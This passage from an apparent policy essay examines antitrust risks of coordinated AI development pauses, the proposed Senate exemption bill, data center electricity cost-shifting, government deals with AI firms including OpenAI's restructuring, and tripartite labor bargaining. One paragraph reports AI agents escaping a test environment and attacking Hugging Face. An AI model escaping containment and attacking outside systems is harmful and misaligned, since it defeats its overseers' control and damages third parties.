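Other outsiders lose if developers don't pause. For example, if an AI model helps an amateur start an epidemic, many of the people who fall ill may never have used a chatbot. Nobody can sue developers for failing to agree to slow down, although a subscriber can sue them for making such an agreement.

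Whether a pause does more good than harm depends on how much it lowers the chance of an accident, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose a six-month pause costs customers $3 billion in lost improvements, and the accident it might prevent would cost $10 trillion. If the pause lowers the chance of that accident by 1 in 1,000, it saves $10 billion on average and is worthwhile, but a reduction of only 1 in 5,000 saves $2 billion on average, which is less than the pause costs. The companies best placed to estimate this reduction are the ones that would make the agreement.

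### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans restraints of trade. Read literally, it would cover almost any contract, since a customer who promises to buy from one seller can't spend the same money with another. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's harms to competition with its benefits. The plaintiff has to show the harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helped competition, for instance by letting them make a product together that neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Such cases can take years.

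Other agreements are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and an agreement to limit output is another. If three cement makers agree to shut their kilns every March, they can't defend the agreement by proving that it made the air cleaner.

Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned a cap on televised college football games. It applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some restraints, but it still ruled against the cap.

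AI developers could try a similar argument, but they can plainly build models without agreeing on anything. The labor exemptions would not help them either, since a pact among developers is not about their employees' pay or working conditions.

AI developers that agreed to a pause could face large antitrust damages. If 30 million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value during a six-month pause, damages would be $12 each, or $36 after tripling, for a total of more than $1 billion. Federal officials could promise not to sue, but Felstead notes that their promise would not bind state attorneys general. Private plaintiffs could also sue.

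### Why an effective pause proves an agreement

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed the most developed proposal for a pause, according to Felstead. It works as follows:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
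5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C, and A discovers that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The version of the scheme determines what happens next.

In the voluntary version, A stops, and B and C decide for themselves whether to follow. They may feel public pressure, but they have made no promise, so Felstead sees little antitrust risk. They also have little reason to stop, because A's trouble gives them a chance to win its customers.

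In the second version, all three have signed a pact, and B and C must stop because A's model failed. A can now be much more confident that it won't lose the lead by reporting the danger. But anyone who sues over the pause has a document that names the competitors and describes the work each gave up. Felstead thinks a court might hold this pact illegal per se.

In the third version, A, B and C each sign a contract with a shared auditor but not with one another. The auditor runs the tests and tells each developer when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct pact, but a failed test at A still halts work at B, much as it would under a direct pact.

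Courts have found agreements among companies that had signed only separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. The distributors accepted most of the demands, and the U.S. Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without proof that they had spoken to one another. Developers who signed up with the auditor because they knew their rivals were doing the same would be in a similar position.

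The pause depends on the incriminating parts of the agreement, so the developers can't solve the problem by leaving them out. Without a binding commitment or a penalty, each developer would profit by carrying on while the others stopped, as each firm would in a pact to limit automation. Without notice, B would not know that A's model had failed, and without inspections, A could not tell whether B had stopped. A vague understanding would be safer in court but would probably collapse when a developer had the most to gain from breaking it.

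Even a promise that one company makes alone can lead to an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone else's consent, but Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the other company would presumably have to accept its assistance. If the two then worked out the terms, a court could treat the result as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

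### Whether safety can be a defense

The developers would want to argue that they paused to protect the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on competitive bidding, which meant a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society said price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court called the defense that competition threatens public safety "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not decide whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe, because Congress had assumed that competition produces better results. An industry that thinks its own competition is dangerous has to make that argument to Congress. A court may therefore refuse to count safety as a benefit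 even under the rule of reason.

Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired its designer. The two cases differ mainly in scale.

The better argument for treating a pause triggered by a failed test differently is that its scope is narrower. It stops only the model that failed and others like it, whereas the engineers' rule covered every project, including those where bidding would have been harmless. The Court left room for narrower rules, saying the society could seek permission for one aimed at deceptively low bids.

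That concession supports shared tests more than pauses. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test with published results would promote competition by letting them compare products. A promise to keep a model off the market takes away their choice to buy it.

### Sharing information

Developers can cooperate in milder ways than a pause. Felstead's list includes testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power and setting technical standards. A joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because sharing them could attract antitrust scrutiny.

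The legal risk depends largely on what the developers tell one another. A warning that a certain trick makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon helps every developer without harming honest customers. Sharing a release schedule, however, can hurt customers. If developer A learns that developer B's next model won't be ready until June, A can postpone its own from February to May. Customers then wait three extra months, even though neither company promised the other anything.

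Data on the speed of progress can show a developer that its rivals are slowing down, which makes it easier for that developer to slow down too. Supporters of pacing hope for this, and the subscribers who are suing fear it. Publishing the data, as OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do, is at least fairer to outsiders than exchanging it privately, because smaller developers and customers can also see it.

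### Guidance, an exemption or a duty to stop

Officials could make safety cooperation less risky without a new law. The Justice Department and the FTC used to have guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's future chairman. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into such collaborations, and several respondents had asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI developers, Felstead reports. He wants new guidelines to describe when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

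Outsiders can submit comments to this inquiry. They also keep their right to sue, because guidelines don't bind the courts, and this limits how much a developer can rely on the guidelines.

A developer could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, a letter giving the department's view of a particular plan. The department doesn't have to consult customers or smaller rivals before it answers.

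In 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go much further, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about serious AI risks, or agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. The risks include theft by countries such as China, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control. Layoffs are not on the list, so developers couldn't use the exemption to slow down to protect office workers' jobs.

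Under the bill, companies that wanted to delay AI together would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of "the specific covered artificial intelligence security risk" and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines this as allowing "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other purpose.

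The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they could not prove their purpose, or if their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. The second ground would cover a pause that gave a reckless rival the lead, but not harm to customers. If the companies proved their purpose, the agreement would stand no matter how much customers had lost.

Outsiders would also find it hard to learn what the companies had agreed. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public and could use them only to seek its own injunctions. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might describe how a model helps people make a pathogen. But that is no reason to hide which companies have paused and for how long. Without those facts, subscribers and small developers may not know they have anything to complain about.

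Makers of open-weight models have a particular reason to want the bill tightened. The part on exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but the part on delays has no such exclusion. It covers limits on the use of AI, including AI that does not belong to the signatories. Two developers that also sell cloud computing could therefore agree to keep a competitor's open-weight model off their servers and claim the exemption. They would still have to prove that hurting the competitor was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose, and a judge would probably be suspicious.

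Felstead suggested a different model in March, based on a law that already protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and successful plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. The act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would let it cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review. This would protect outsiders better than the Senate bill, which sets no time limit, but it would leave developers with more legal risk.

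Congress could also require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

A statute would give outsiders the most say. Voters choose legislators, committees can hear from small developers and safety groups, and the public can normally comment on the regulations that follow. Legislators are also accountable to people who might be harmed in an accident, while the signatories to a private agreement are not.

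A statute would also bind more outsiders than a pact, because small developers and makers of open-weight models would have to obey it whether or not they had wanted a pause. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. An American law would do little to restrain developers in China.

Congress may also act too late. Amodei wrote in June that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. That same month, Felstead saw no sign that a duty to stop was coming. In September, President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

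### Shelter for a cartel

The call for an exemption met strong resistance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". They do not oppose safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides leadership. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

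Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead.

The companies could also profit directly from a pause. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year training new models, mostly to avoid falling behind one another. A six-month pause would save each of them $5 billion while their subscribers kept paying. They would benefit financially even if the pause prevented no accidents, so their support for it is poor evidence that it is needed.

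Felstead replies that Congress and the agencies can write an exemption narrowly enough to exclude ordinary collusion. He doesn't want to free AI developers from antitrust law in general, partly because the industry is already concentrated. In March he suggested requiring specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and a transparent process with a time limit. The Senate bill sets no time limit and keeps the companies' notices secret. It relies mainly on making the companies prove their purpose if sued.

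That "exclusive purpose" test is a weak safeguard because it could discourage a useful pause and let a sham one through. An honest developer that paused because of a real danger would also save its $5 billion, and a plaintiff's lawyer would question whether the saving was an insubstantial part of the plan. A dishonest developer could write a convincing notice and keep its motives out of its emails.

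Conditions that depend on facts would be harder to fake. An exemption could apply only after an independent evaluator found that a specific model had failed a published test, and it could lapse after 90 days unless the evaluator found that the danger remained. A developer could not start a pause merely because it no longer wanted to compete. The evaluator would need to be independent, which is difficult if the developers choose and pay it.

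Refusing any exemption protects subscribers from a cartel, but it leaves people who could be harmed by an accident dependent on each developer's willingness to stop alone. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that those people are in more danger if private agreements control AI safety. He may be right about a secret agreement with no outside checks. But it is harder to see how they would be worse off if every developer stopped work on a model that an independent evaluator had found could help someone start an epidemic.

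## When a government is the one making the deal

Agreements between AI developers leave out nearly everyone they affect. A deal with a government looks different because voters choose the officials who sign it. Those officials answer to everybody, so in a sense nobody is left out, and people who dislike the result can vote them out.

This argument works only if the people who bear the cost can vote for the officials who sign, and if those officials have some reason to care about that cost. Voters also need to learn the terms early enough to react.

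*Contract Theory and the Failures of Public-Private Contracting* (Epstein 2013) explains why officials may not care about harm to the people a contract affects. New Jersey paid private halfway houses half of what an inmate costs in a state prison. The companies saved money on security, and inmates regularly escaped, or were raped or killed there. The state kept its savings, and the inmates had little political power. A state that bought an AI system to process welfare claims could make a similar choice, since the savings would appear in its budget and the people wrongly refused benefits might not vote in large numbers.

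### How data centers can raise other people's electricity bills

A household can't choose which company delivers its electricity, because states usually give one utility a monopoly. An appointed or elected public utility commission controls the utility's prices. In a rate case, the commission decides how much the utility may collect in total and how to divide that sum among households, shops and factories. Since they all share one network, there is no single correct way to divide its cost. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue that utilities exploit this ambiguity to make the public pay for data centers.

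A utility can shift costs to its other customers most directly through a special contract, which sets a price for one large customer. Suppose a data center costs a utility $100 million a year to serve, and the utility offers a price of $80 million to keep the project from going to a neighboring state. At the next rate case, the utility asks to recover the missing $20 million from its million other customers, who would each pay $20 more a year. No household would hire a lawyer over $20, just as none of the 140 small publishers could afford to object to a licence.

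Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings about special contracts with data centers. Few outsiders took part, and commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Commissions readily let utilities keep the terms secret, so nobody could check the claim that other customers would pay nothing extra. Regulators also face political pressure, because the governor may already have announced the project. Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review these contracts.

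Duke Energy gave a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from buying power from a more efficient rival. Duke's internal documents included a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. This became public only because the rival sued under antitrust law. The customer was not a data center, but a utility could do the same for one.

Costs can also cross state lines. In December 2023 PJM, which runs the electric grid from New Jersey to Chicago, approved $5 billion of new transmission projects because old power plants were closing and data centers were growing quickly, mostly in Virginia. PJM assigned roughly 10% of the cost, or $500 million, to Maryland's utilities. The utilities collect about two-thirds of their transmission costs from households, so households would pay about $330 million. Maryland also benefits from a more reliable grid, but its residents can't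 vote for the Virginia officials who approved the data centers.

A data center can cut its bill by using less power when total demand peaks, because many large customers pay for the network according to their use at that moment. Suppose the network costs $100 million a year and a data center uses 200 of the 1,000 megawatts consumed at the peak, so it pays $20 million. If it cuts its peak use to 50 megawatts, the total falls to 850 and it pays about $6 million. Everyone else then pays about $94 million for the same network instead of $80 million. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that lower demand at the peak can also reduce the price of power.

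Finally, a utility may build lines for a data center that never opens. Commissions have begun to guard against this. In July 2025 Ohio's commission required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In November 2025 Virginia created a separate rate class for its largest utility's biggest customers, with long contracts and minimum payments starting in 2027.

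These terms are public and apply to every customer of the same kind, as Martin and Peskoe recommend. But if AEP builds regional lines for data centers that then use little power, PJM's formula could still pass part of the cost to customers of other utilities.

Martin and Peskoe show that utilities have a motive and several ways to shift costs to other customers, but they can't show how much money has moved because the prices are secret. A data center could overpay and hold down other customers' bills, though Martin and Peskoe think a utility that charged too much would lose the project to another state. DTE's contracts for the Saline site reached Michigan's commission with much of the text blacked out. If the prices were public, customers could check OpenAI's promise that the project will not raise their bills.

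### What voters did in November 2026

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may hear of a data center only shortly before the council votes on it. Residents in some places have since voted on data centers themselves. On 3 November 2026, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Nine of these 40 results were nonbinding. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

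Voters' concerns about data centers included electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). In Ashville, Ohio, voters threw out a summary of terms that the village had adopted to guide its negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company. Voters in Grove City, also in Ohio, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs at least 500,000 gallons of water a day.

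These votes are good evidence that a council may sign a deal its residents don't want. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Referendums also leave out some people the deal affects, such as an electrician who wanted the work but lives 20 miles away and can't vote in Ashville.

A local vote also cannot change an electricity contract. Grove City can turn away a data center, but if the project moves to another town served by the same utility, Grove City's residents may still help pay for the project's power lines.

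### Asking the government for a rule

AI developers also lobby for laws, sometimes together and with the support of construction unions. Antitrust law generally doesn't forbid competitors from campaigning together for a law, even one that harms other people, because of a rule called Noerr-Pennington immunity.

The first half of the name comes from a fight between railroads and trucking companies. A group of railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucks, partly with publicity that seemed to come from independent groups. They also helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if their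 purpose is to destroy a competitor.

The second half comes from *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the coal case that also limited the labor exemption. The union and the large coal companies had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. The Court held that the request was legal even if they meant to drive small companies out of business. But if the union promised the large companies that it would itself impose the wage on their competitors, the labor exemption would not protect that promise.

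Noerr-Pennington immunity covers lobbying by anyone, while the labor exemption covers certain agreements between unions and employers. The AI developer that had to employ 500 people to review sensitive conversations could safely join its union in asking Congress to require the same of every developer, and a smaller rival that couldn't afford the reviewers would have no antitrust claim over the lobbying.

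Officials who grant such requests are usually safe from antitrust liability too. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a company that controlled most of the billboards in a South Carolina city had friends in the city government, which restricted new billboards just as a competitor was moving in. The Court refused to make an exception for officials who conspire with a company, because officials often agree to do what some group of citizens wants.

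The immunity does not cover a sham, such as a baseless objection that a company files with a regulator only to delay a competitor. It may also not cover private rule-making. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a private standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many states and cities adopted that code as law, but the Court still denied the steel companies immunity. AI developers that used a private standards body to shut out open-weight models could also be denied immunity.

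These limits would not help most people on the losing side of a lobbying campaign. There is a good reason for the immunity, since citizens should be free to tell their government what they want, even for selfish reasons. But it means that a resident who wants a moratorium can respond only by lobbying too, and OpenAI can afford to do more of it.

### Bargains in place of rules

A government can bargain with one company at a time instead of making a rule for everybody. Steven Davidoff and David Zaring (2009) named this practice in *Regulation by Deal*, an article about the financial crisis. In 2008 American officials helped one bank buy another, took majority ownership of the insurer AIG and let Lehman Brothers fail. Each company got different terms. Davidoff and Zaring explained that officials made deals partly because their ordinary legal powers were poorly suited to the emergency.

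When an American agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and explain its final decision, a process called notice and comment. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. A small company can use the comment period to point out a cost the agency overlooked, but it has no comparable opportunity when officials negotiate privately with its larger rival.

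In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

The missing right to comment matters less here because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual procedure. Under an ordinary rule, though, every exporter would have known what it had to pay or do. The arrangement also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales, since it would earn $150 million on every $1 billion sold. The government is supposed to use export controls to decide whether the sales are dangerous.

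A deal of doubtful legality can last if the people best placed to challenge it are the ones who signed it. The deal with Nvidia and AMD faced serious legal objections, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for considering an export licence application. But the two companies had agreed to pay, and they had little reason to sue the government that issues their licences. Someone who feared that the chips would strengthen China's army would probably have no standing, because that danger does not affect her in particular.

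The British government's deals are gentler. In 2025 it signed and published legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It agreed with OpenAI to explore investment in data centers, uses of AI in public services, and cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities.

A British novelist loses no rights through such a memorandum, but she may worry that ministers who want OpenAI's investment will hesitate to offend it. In the same period, those ministers were deciding whether AI developers could train on copyrighted works without permission. They held a public consultation on that question, which received more than 11,000 responses, but held none on the memorandum with OpenAI.

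The United States has also relied on voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

### Two attorneys general and OpenAI's nonprofit

The best evidence about deals made by governments comes from OpenAI's restructuring, because officials bargained on behalf of people who were not part of the negotiations and got something for them.

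OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it planned to end that control. The beneficiaries of a charity are usually too numerous to defend themselves, so the law lets a state's attorney general act for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

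Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. It agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to keep it under the nonprofit. In October 2025 both said they would not object, in return for commitments that Bonta recorded in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

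- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet with Bonta's office every quarter.
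- The nonprofit gives Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

Other people could do little except write letters. The San Francisco Foundation and other groups petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued. He and Shivon Zilis also applied for relator status, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict left open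 whether a donor may challenge such a conversion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Bonta or OpenAI can take a dispute about their agreement to a court in San Francisco. The terms apply only to the two of them, so someone harmed by a model that the safety committee should have stopped would probably fail if she sued as a third-party beneficiary.

The state's own powers under the agreement are also limited. Notice gives Bonta time to go to court but not a veto. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

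Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). That weakens critic Robert Weissman's claim to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory". But the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the agreement's first year.

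In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about earlier escapes. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He sued under unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which don't depend on the 2025 agreement.

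The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the agreement's promise of "timely information" about OpenAI's operations did not give the state what it needed. The lawsuit may do more than the agreement for outsiders, because it alleges a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community at large, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

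It is also odd for two state officials to represent humanity. Delaware has about a million people, and nobody in Nairobi or Manila can vote for its attorney general. Under the California agreement, OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties. This helps Californians but does nothing for most of the people the nonprofit exists to benefit.

### In defense of deals

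Officials can fairly defend a deal by pointing to what would have happened without one. If the attorneys general had not bargained with OpenAI, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business. Musk's lawsuit did not stop the restructuring, and nobody else was in a good position to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general also got terms written for OpenAI's particular structure, which a general rule could hardly have provided.

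Deals can also be faster than rules, though not always. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer dismissed the attorneys general's agreements as "a hastily arranged deal", but Jennings had spent more than a year on her review. The chip arrangement was much quicker, mainly because officials had to consult only the companies. Speed is a good reason to skip consultation in a bank run, when a day's delay may be ruinous, but a poor one for a data center that will stand for decades.

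A government can revise some deals easily. In December 2025 President Trump offered Nvidia new terms that would let it sell a more powerful chip to China and give the government 25%. The next month he imposed that share as a tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way to China, which at least put the terms in a public document. Other deals are much harder to change. A utility can't take back a power line it has already built. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a future attorney general who wanted stricter terms would have to persuade OpenAI or sue.

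Voters can punish officials for a bad deal, but only if they know the terms and can vote for the people responsible. Voters elect utility commissioners in only ten states. Elections also come after officials sign, which is one reason some countries give unions and employers' organizations a formal part in writing rules. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, set a condition in advance by passing a measure that requires a company seeking certain tax incentives for a very large data center to first give the community a financial guarantee.

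## Tripartite bargaining and the extension of agreements to outsiders

Under tripartism, government, employers' organizations and unions make rules together. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, works this way. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference.

When OpenAI and the construction unions campaign against moratoriums, they are lobbying, because legislators can ignore them. A contractor and a union that agree on wages are bargaining, but their contract covers only the contractor's workforce. In a tripartite system, officials commit to negotiating with organized interests, and often to enforcing the result on everyone. The organizations in turn have to persuade their members to accept it.

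Political scientists call the broader system corporatism. Philippe Schmitter defined it in 1974 as a system in which the state recognizes a limited number of organizations and gives each a monopoly on representing its category, such as metalworkers or farmers. In return, the organizations accept some control over how they choose their leaders and what they demand. Schmitter contrasted this with pluralism, in which any number of groups form freely and compete for influence. He also distinguished regimes that created and controlled the organizations, such as Portugal's dictatorship, from countries such as Sweden, where independent organizations became so important that governments had to work with them.

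A monopoly on representation makes bargaining quicker, because a minister knows whom to negotiate with. It is worse for people whose organization ignores them, since they can't start a rival and demand the organization's seat.

### Why the size of an organization matters

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that large organizations are preferable because their members bear more of the waste they cause. If a group whose members earn 1% of a country's income wins a rule that wastes $100 million, its members bear about $1 million of the waste, so they profit if the rule brings them more than that. Such a group has no reason to stop until the country loses about 100 times what the group gains. If the members earned half the country's income, they would bear $50 million of the waste and would reject a rule that brought them only $20 million.

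The electricians' union, the IBEW, is narrow in this sense, since its members are fewer than 1 in 150 American workers. A union that covered most of the workforce would also include clerks, and would have to weigh their jobs against the construction work. The AFL-CIO's June 2026 resolution asked for both union-built data centers and limits on AI in the workplace, which is roughly the compromise Olson's argument predicts for a federation that includes both electricians and clerks.

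Large organizations can still neglect a minority, as the Black railroad firemen found in the 1940s. In 1988 the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill also argued that bargaining by industry can be worse than bargaining in single firms or for the whole country. A union in one firm can't push wages far above those of competing firms without losing jobs, and a national union's own members bear most of the harm from excessive wages. An industry-wide union escapes both limits because all the firms raise their prices together and customers elsewhere pay. Later research has given this argument only mixed support, but it is a reason for caution, since most agreements that governments extend to outsiders cover a single industry.

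### How a government extends an agreement

An extension is a government act that applies a collective agreement to employers and workers who did not sign it. *Collective Agreements* (Hayter and Visser, 2018) traces extension back more than a century. The practice spread during the Great Depression, when organized employers feared that firms paying less would undercut them.

Suppose a country's translation agencies employ 20,000 translators. Ten large agencies with 1,200 translators each belong to an employers' association, and 800 small ones with 10 each do not. The association and a union agree that an agency must give four months' notice before it replaces a translator with AI, and must pay 1% of wages into a retraining fund. An extension would typically go like this:

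1. The association, the union or both ask the labor minister to extend the agreement.
2. The ministry checks whether the agreement represents enough of the industry. The ten agencies employ 60% of the translators, which would satisfy most countries.
3. The small agencies and their translators get a chance to object.
4. The minister decides, sometimes after a council of employers and unions has given its advice. In some countries she must also consider the public interest.
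5. If she approves, the agreement binds all 810 agencies. A small agency may be able to apply for an exemption, but it can't simply opt out, as an author can from an extended collective licence.

The 60% is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because officials usually count everyone who works for a member of the employers' association, whether or not they belong to the union. If only 2,000 translators had joined the union, the agreement would still pass with the active support of 10% of the translators and about 1% of the agencies. Switzerland normally requires the association to include half of the firms as well as half of the workers, a test the ten agencies would fail.

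The ILO's Collective Agreements Recommendation of 1951 (Recommendation 91) describes three safeguards for extending an agreement. National law may require that the agreement already cover a number of employers and workers that the authorities consider "sufficiently representative", that an organization that signed the agreement request the extension, as a general rule, and that the employers and workers whom the extension would cover get an opportunity to "submit their observations".

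These protections are weak. The recommendation does not bind ILO members and leaves the threshold to each country. The rule about requests mostly protects the signatories, since it stops a minister from extending a private agreement that they never meant for the whole industry. Only the right to comment is meant for outsiders, and the minister need not follow or answer their comments. That right also covers only employers and workers within the industry, which leaves out a publisher that will pay more for translations and a graduate who hopes to become a translator.

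Even so, extension is better for outsiders than a private version of the same bargain. In the alleged coal agreement, the large companies relied on a secret promise from the union. Under an extension law, they would have to ask an official, who could refuse, and the small mines could object before the official decided.

Countries use the power to extend agreements very differently. Hayter and Visser estimated how much extension adds to the share of workers covered by collective agreements. Their figures, mostly from the mid-2010s, are rough because few countries measure coverage both before and after extension.

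| Country | Main test of representativeness | Coverage added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| France | Unions that negotiate must represent over 30% of employees | 30 |
| Finland | Agreement covers over half of employees, or the industry has a bargaining tradition | 16 |
| Switzerland | Employers' association includes half of firms and employs over half of workers, with some exceptions | 13 |
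| Netherlands | Employers' association employs over 60% of workers, or less in special cases | 9 |
| Germany | Agreement is of "overriding importance" (until 2015, it had to cover half of workers) | 1 |

Sweden and Denmark have no extension law, but collective agreements there still cover a large share of workers. Unions press unorganized firms to sign an agreement that commits them to the industry's standard terms. A small Swedish firm therefore signs for itself, though perhaps reluctantly. The United States has no extension law either, and agreements there cover few workers.

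### The small firms left out of a European law

The European Union lets employers' organizations and unions negotiate agreements that can become law. In December 1995 two employers' organizations, UNICE and CEEP, agreed with the European Trade Union Confederation on parental leave. The deal guaranteed at least three months' leave, according to European Voice's *Small firms contest deal on child care* (1996), and EU ministers made it a directive in June 1996.

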